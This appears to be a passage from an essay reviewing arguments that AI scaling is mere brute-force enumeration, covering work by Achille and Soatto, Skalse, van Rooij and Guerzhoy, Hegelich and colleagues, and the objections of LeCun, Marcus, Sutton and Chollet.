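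Zhan and colleagues explain the long tail of failures by a property they call criticality, where a small change to a question can require a completely different answer. One of their examples is Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians proved early on for some small exponents but took centuries to prove in general. A system that had only memorised answers would fail as soon as the question changed. Many tasks may have criticality, but a long tail is weak evidence that they do. As Schaeffer's team showed for repeated sampling, a mixture of easy and hard problems can produce a power law even if the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially.

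### When brute force passes for intelligence

Achille and Soatto state the worry about enumeration most exactly with their "savant", a system that succeeds by brute force because its running time is not penalized. Their theory also includes the converse result that a system that uses past data to find a solution 2ᵇ times faster must have learned at least b bits about that solution.

To prove results like this, they first had to define how long a search takes when it involves luck. Suppose a program has to find a 40-bit password. Trying everything takes up to 2⁴⁰ steps. A program that guesses the first 10 bits and tries every possibility for the rest takes only 2³⁰ steps, but it succeeds in just one run out of 2¹⁰. Guessing has made the successful run shorter without reducing the work. Achille and Soatto therefore divide the number of steps by the probability of success:

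τ = T / ν(h)

Here h is a written-out solution, T is its length and ν(h) is the probability that the system writes it. A code based on the system's predictions would store h in ℓ = −log₂ ν(h) bits, so the formula is equivalent to

τ = 2^ℓ × T

This resembles the time limit for Levin search, except that training can now shorten ℓ.

The same formula explains why pretraining reduces the need for enumeration. Loss is the average code length per token, so if a model's loss on a 1,000-token solution fell from 0.80 to 0.76 nats per token, its chance of writing exactly that solution would rise by a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Its chance of solving the problem would usually rise by much less, because many other solutions would also be correct. Still, the theory implies that lowering loss can save an enormous amount of search.

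Achille and Soatto rightly warn against judging progress by accuracy alone. But savants appear only as resources become unlimited, so the theory does not show that any existing model is one.

The critics recommend measuring success per unit of compute, which researchers could do by giving successive models the same problems. The compute needed to solve them should fall if the models are learning, but would stay the same if they were only enumerating candidates. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples where FunSearch had needed millions, which suggests learning. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many tokens an earlier model would have needed.

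Achille and Soatto also show that the simplest kind of repeated sampling, which runs each attempt to the end before drawing another, can take infinitely long on average because a few attempts may run for an enormous time. They recommend dividing time among several approaches, as a mathematician might set aside a difficult proof and return to it later.

### The trouble with "eventually"

*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* (Skalse, 2023) points out that a common argument for scaling also works for a lookup table. The argument is that predicting text perfectly would require general intelligence, and that prediction keeps improving with scale, so scale will eventually produce general intelligence. But a table that stores every passage in its training text, along with the word that came next, would also predict as well as possible given enough text and memory. Nobody expects to build general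 intelligence this way. A table covering every possible ten-token passage would need about 10⁴⁷ entries.

The argument for scaling therefore has to show how fast models improve with scale, as well as that they improve. The enumeration picture is weakest on this point, which is the feasibility claim again. Researchers have measured how fast loss falls for neural networks, and it falls vastly faster than it would for a lookup table. They have no comparable law for how fast abilities appear.

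Skalse also warns that a method can work well for a while and then stop. A ladder's height grows in proportion to the material used, but no ladder will reach the moon. Decision trees, which classify things through a series of simple questions, can correctly label 45 per cent of the pictures in a well-known test but will never reach 99 per cent. The warning is sound, but it applies to any trend, so it can't be used to predict where the scaling trend will end.

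A deeper objection is that language models may rely on memorisation. A child might pass an arithmetic test by learning that anything times 0 is 0 and that 11 times a single digit repeats the digit, without being able to multiply two unfamiliar numbers. Skalse suspected that GPT-3 did something similar, because it could play decent chess but failed at small mazes described in words. On this view, language models might be vast collections of shallow rules, like a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees.

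One commenter replied that several of the arguments would also prove that people are not intelligent, because most people can learn chess but could not fold a protein even if someone told them the rules, and people forget things all the time. The commenter also asked why a huge collection of simple rules could not be intelligent. Skalse answered that brains and neural networks learn in different ways, so a limit on one need not apply to the other. Skalse thought it mattered more how much data a system needs and how well it copes with situations unlike those in its training.

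Newer models have made the examples from GPT-3 out of date, and memorisation cannot explain proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. The question about unfamiliar situations is still a good one, because the models in Sun and colleagues' bouncing-ball experiments rarely found a new kind of solution. Skalse set out to collect only arguments against scaling, and did not think that any of them strongly refuted it.

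### Is learning human-like behaviour intractable?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go much further. They claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by learning from data, whatever method they use.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and free access to every learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs of situations and human behaviours, drawn from a probability distribution called 𝒟. Ingenia wants a program A, below some maximum length, that satisfies

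Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

B is the set of all behaviours the program could choose, B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, and ε is a small margin. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better.

The proof is a reduction, which means that it uses a solution to one problem to solve another that is known to be hard. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples, each consisting of a string of bits and a yes-or-no answer. They promise that either a short program can predict every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved a result that makes this problem NP-hard, and most experts believe that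 no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Give the examples to Ingenia's learning method as if they were situations and behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on new examples.
3. If the program beats a coin, a short predictor exists. If it does not, there is none.

A fast method for Ingenia's problem would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Presumably no such method exists, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's task is infeasible. They call existing systems "decoys" that distort our understanding of human thought.

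The argument starts from most of its opponents' assumptions, including that the mind is a kind of computation. It is also right that a human-like program could exist without anyone being able to find it. Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the weak point is step 1. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern, including extremely well hidden ones. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players follow the rules, for instance, and the scenes people react to have regularities of their own. A method could learn from human behaviour and still fail on the hidden patterns, so it would not help with Perfect-vs-Chance.

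The proof would hold if Ingenia's method were required to work for every possible distribution, but it would then show only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would apply to recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. It would then show that computers cannot feasibly learn this task, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012.

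Defenders of the proof might look for human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no amount of data would let a program predict the result. Guerzhoy replies that a failure to predict such messages would not be interesting. A successful proof would need to define human-like behaviour exactly and deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The guess-and-check experiments suggest that neural networks prefer simple patterns, which is a great advantage in a world that has many of them. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-like AI is unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

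Even a repaired proof would not show that scaling is enumeration. It would apply to every method of learning from data, however well guided.

### Can a fixed system keep having new ideas?

A more recent paper, *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026), starts from the view that enumeration is not intelligence. It defines open-ended intelligence as the ability to keep building new frameworks of concepts and purposes, and argues that scaled-up models cannot do this because they only get closer to the statistics of their training data.

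Their main theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. Let H be the history of all the frameworks a system has built after n steps. If the system is a fixed program with a fixed starting point and no input, anyone can reproduce H by running the program for n steps, so

K(H) ≤ K(program) + 2 log₂ n + constant

Hegelich and colleagues then assume that each new framework adds at least c bits that nobody could have computed from the earlier ones. In that case

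K(H) ≥ K(starting framework) + c × n

The second quantity grows much faster than the first, so the two statements cannot both stay true forever, and a fixed, closed system must eventually run out of new frameworks.

"Eventually" could also be a very long way off. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains up to 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If each new framework added one bit, the theorem would not rule anything out until about 16 trillion frameworks later. Real systems also aren't closed, since developers train them on new data and they receive questions, test results and rewards. Hegelich and colleagues list outside information as one way around the limit. They also accept that the theorem applies to every individual agent, including people, so it doesn't identify anything that people have and scaled-up models lack.

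The assumption about novelty is also too easy to satisfy. A sequence of coin tosses satisfies it, because each toss adds a new, incompressible bit, but nobody would call the sequence intelligent. Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information, regardless of whether that information is valuable.

The paper is more convincing about enumeration. A very short program can list every possible history of ideas, including all the brilliant ones. Hegelich and colleagues argue that this is not open-ended intelligence, because the program never rejects anything. Picking out one brilliant history takes about as much information as the history itself contains, as the librarians find in Borges's story. But this objection doesn't apply to gradient descent or reinforcement learning, which both reject what works badly.

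### What LeCun, Marcus, Sutton and Chollet object to

The best-known critics of scaling mostly have other complaints. Yann LeCun thinks that language models lack a world model, an internal simulation that a system can use to predict the effects of its actions and to plan. He points out that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. On this view, the problem is that language models learn from the wrong kind of data.

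LeCun has also argued that errors build up as a model writes, by the same arithmetic that makes long tasks harder than short ones. If one token in a thousand is wrong and the model never corrects a mistake, an answer of 10,000 tokens will be correct only 0.005 per cent of the time. But the leading models can detect and correct mistakes, and some of OpenAI's 2026 proofs took millions of tokens to find.

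Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects that neural networks do not reliably learn general rules. In the 1990s he trained a small network to copy even numbers written in binary, and it failed to copy odd ones. He has long wanted to combine networks with symbolic programs, which apply a rule the same way to every case. In 2025 he argued that the success of models that write and run code supported his view. The mathematics results of 2026 can be read the same way, since many relied on the proof checker Lean, but the models still had to find the proofs.

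Richard Sutton named search in *The Bitter Lesson* as one of the two methods that scale, and he objects to language models for other reasons. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called them a dead end because they learn to imitate what people say and have no goals of their own in the world. He also objected that they do not keep learning from experience once people are using them. Reinforcement learning with a checker partly addresses his objections, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts, but that learning normally stops when the company releases the model.

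François Chollet comes closest to making the enumeration objection. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, because a developer with unlimited data can train a system in almost any particular skill. His ARC test consists of small visual puzzles, each with only a few examples to learn from. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. All the entries together solved 49 per cent, and Chollet's team concluded that the test was too vulnerable to brute force.

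In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute. Chollet suggested that o3 was searching through possible chains of thought, with a trained model guiding the search. He objected to the cost, and the next version of the test reports cost alongside accuracy, much as Achille and Soatto recommend. But he wrote that brute force alone could not explain the result.
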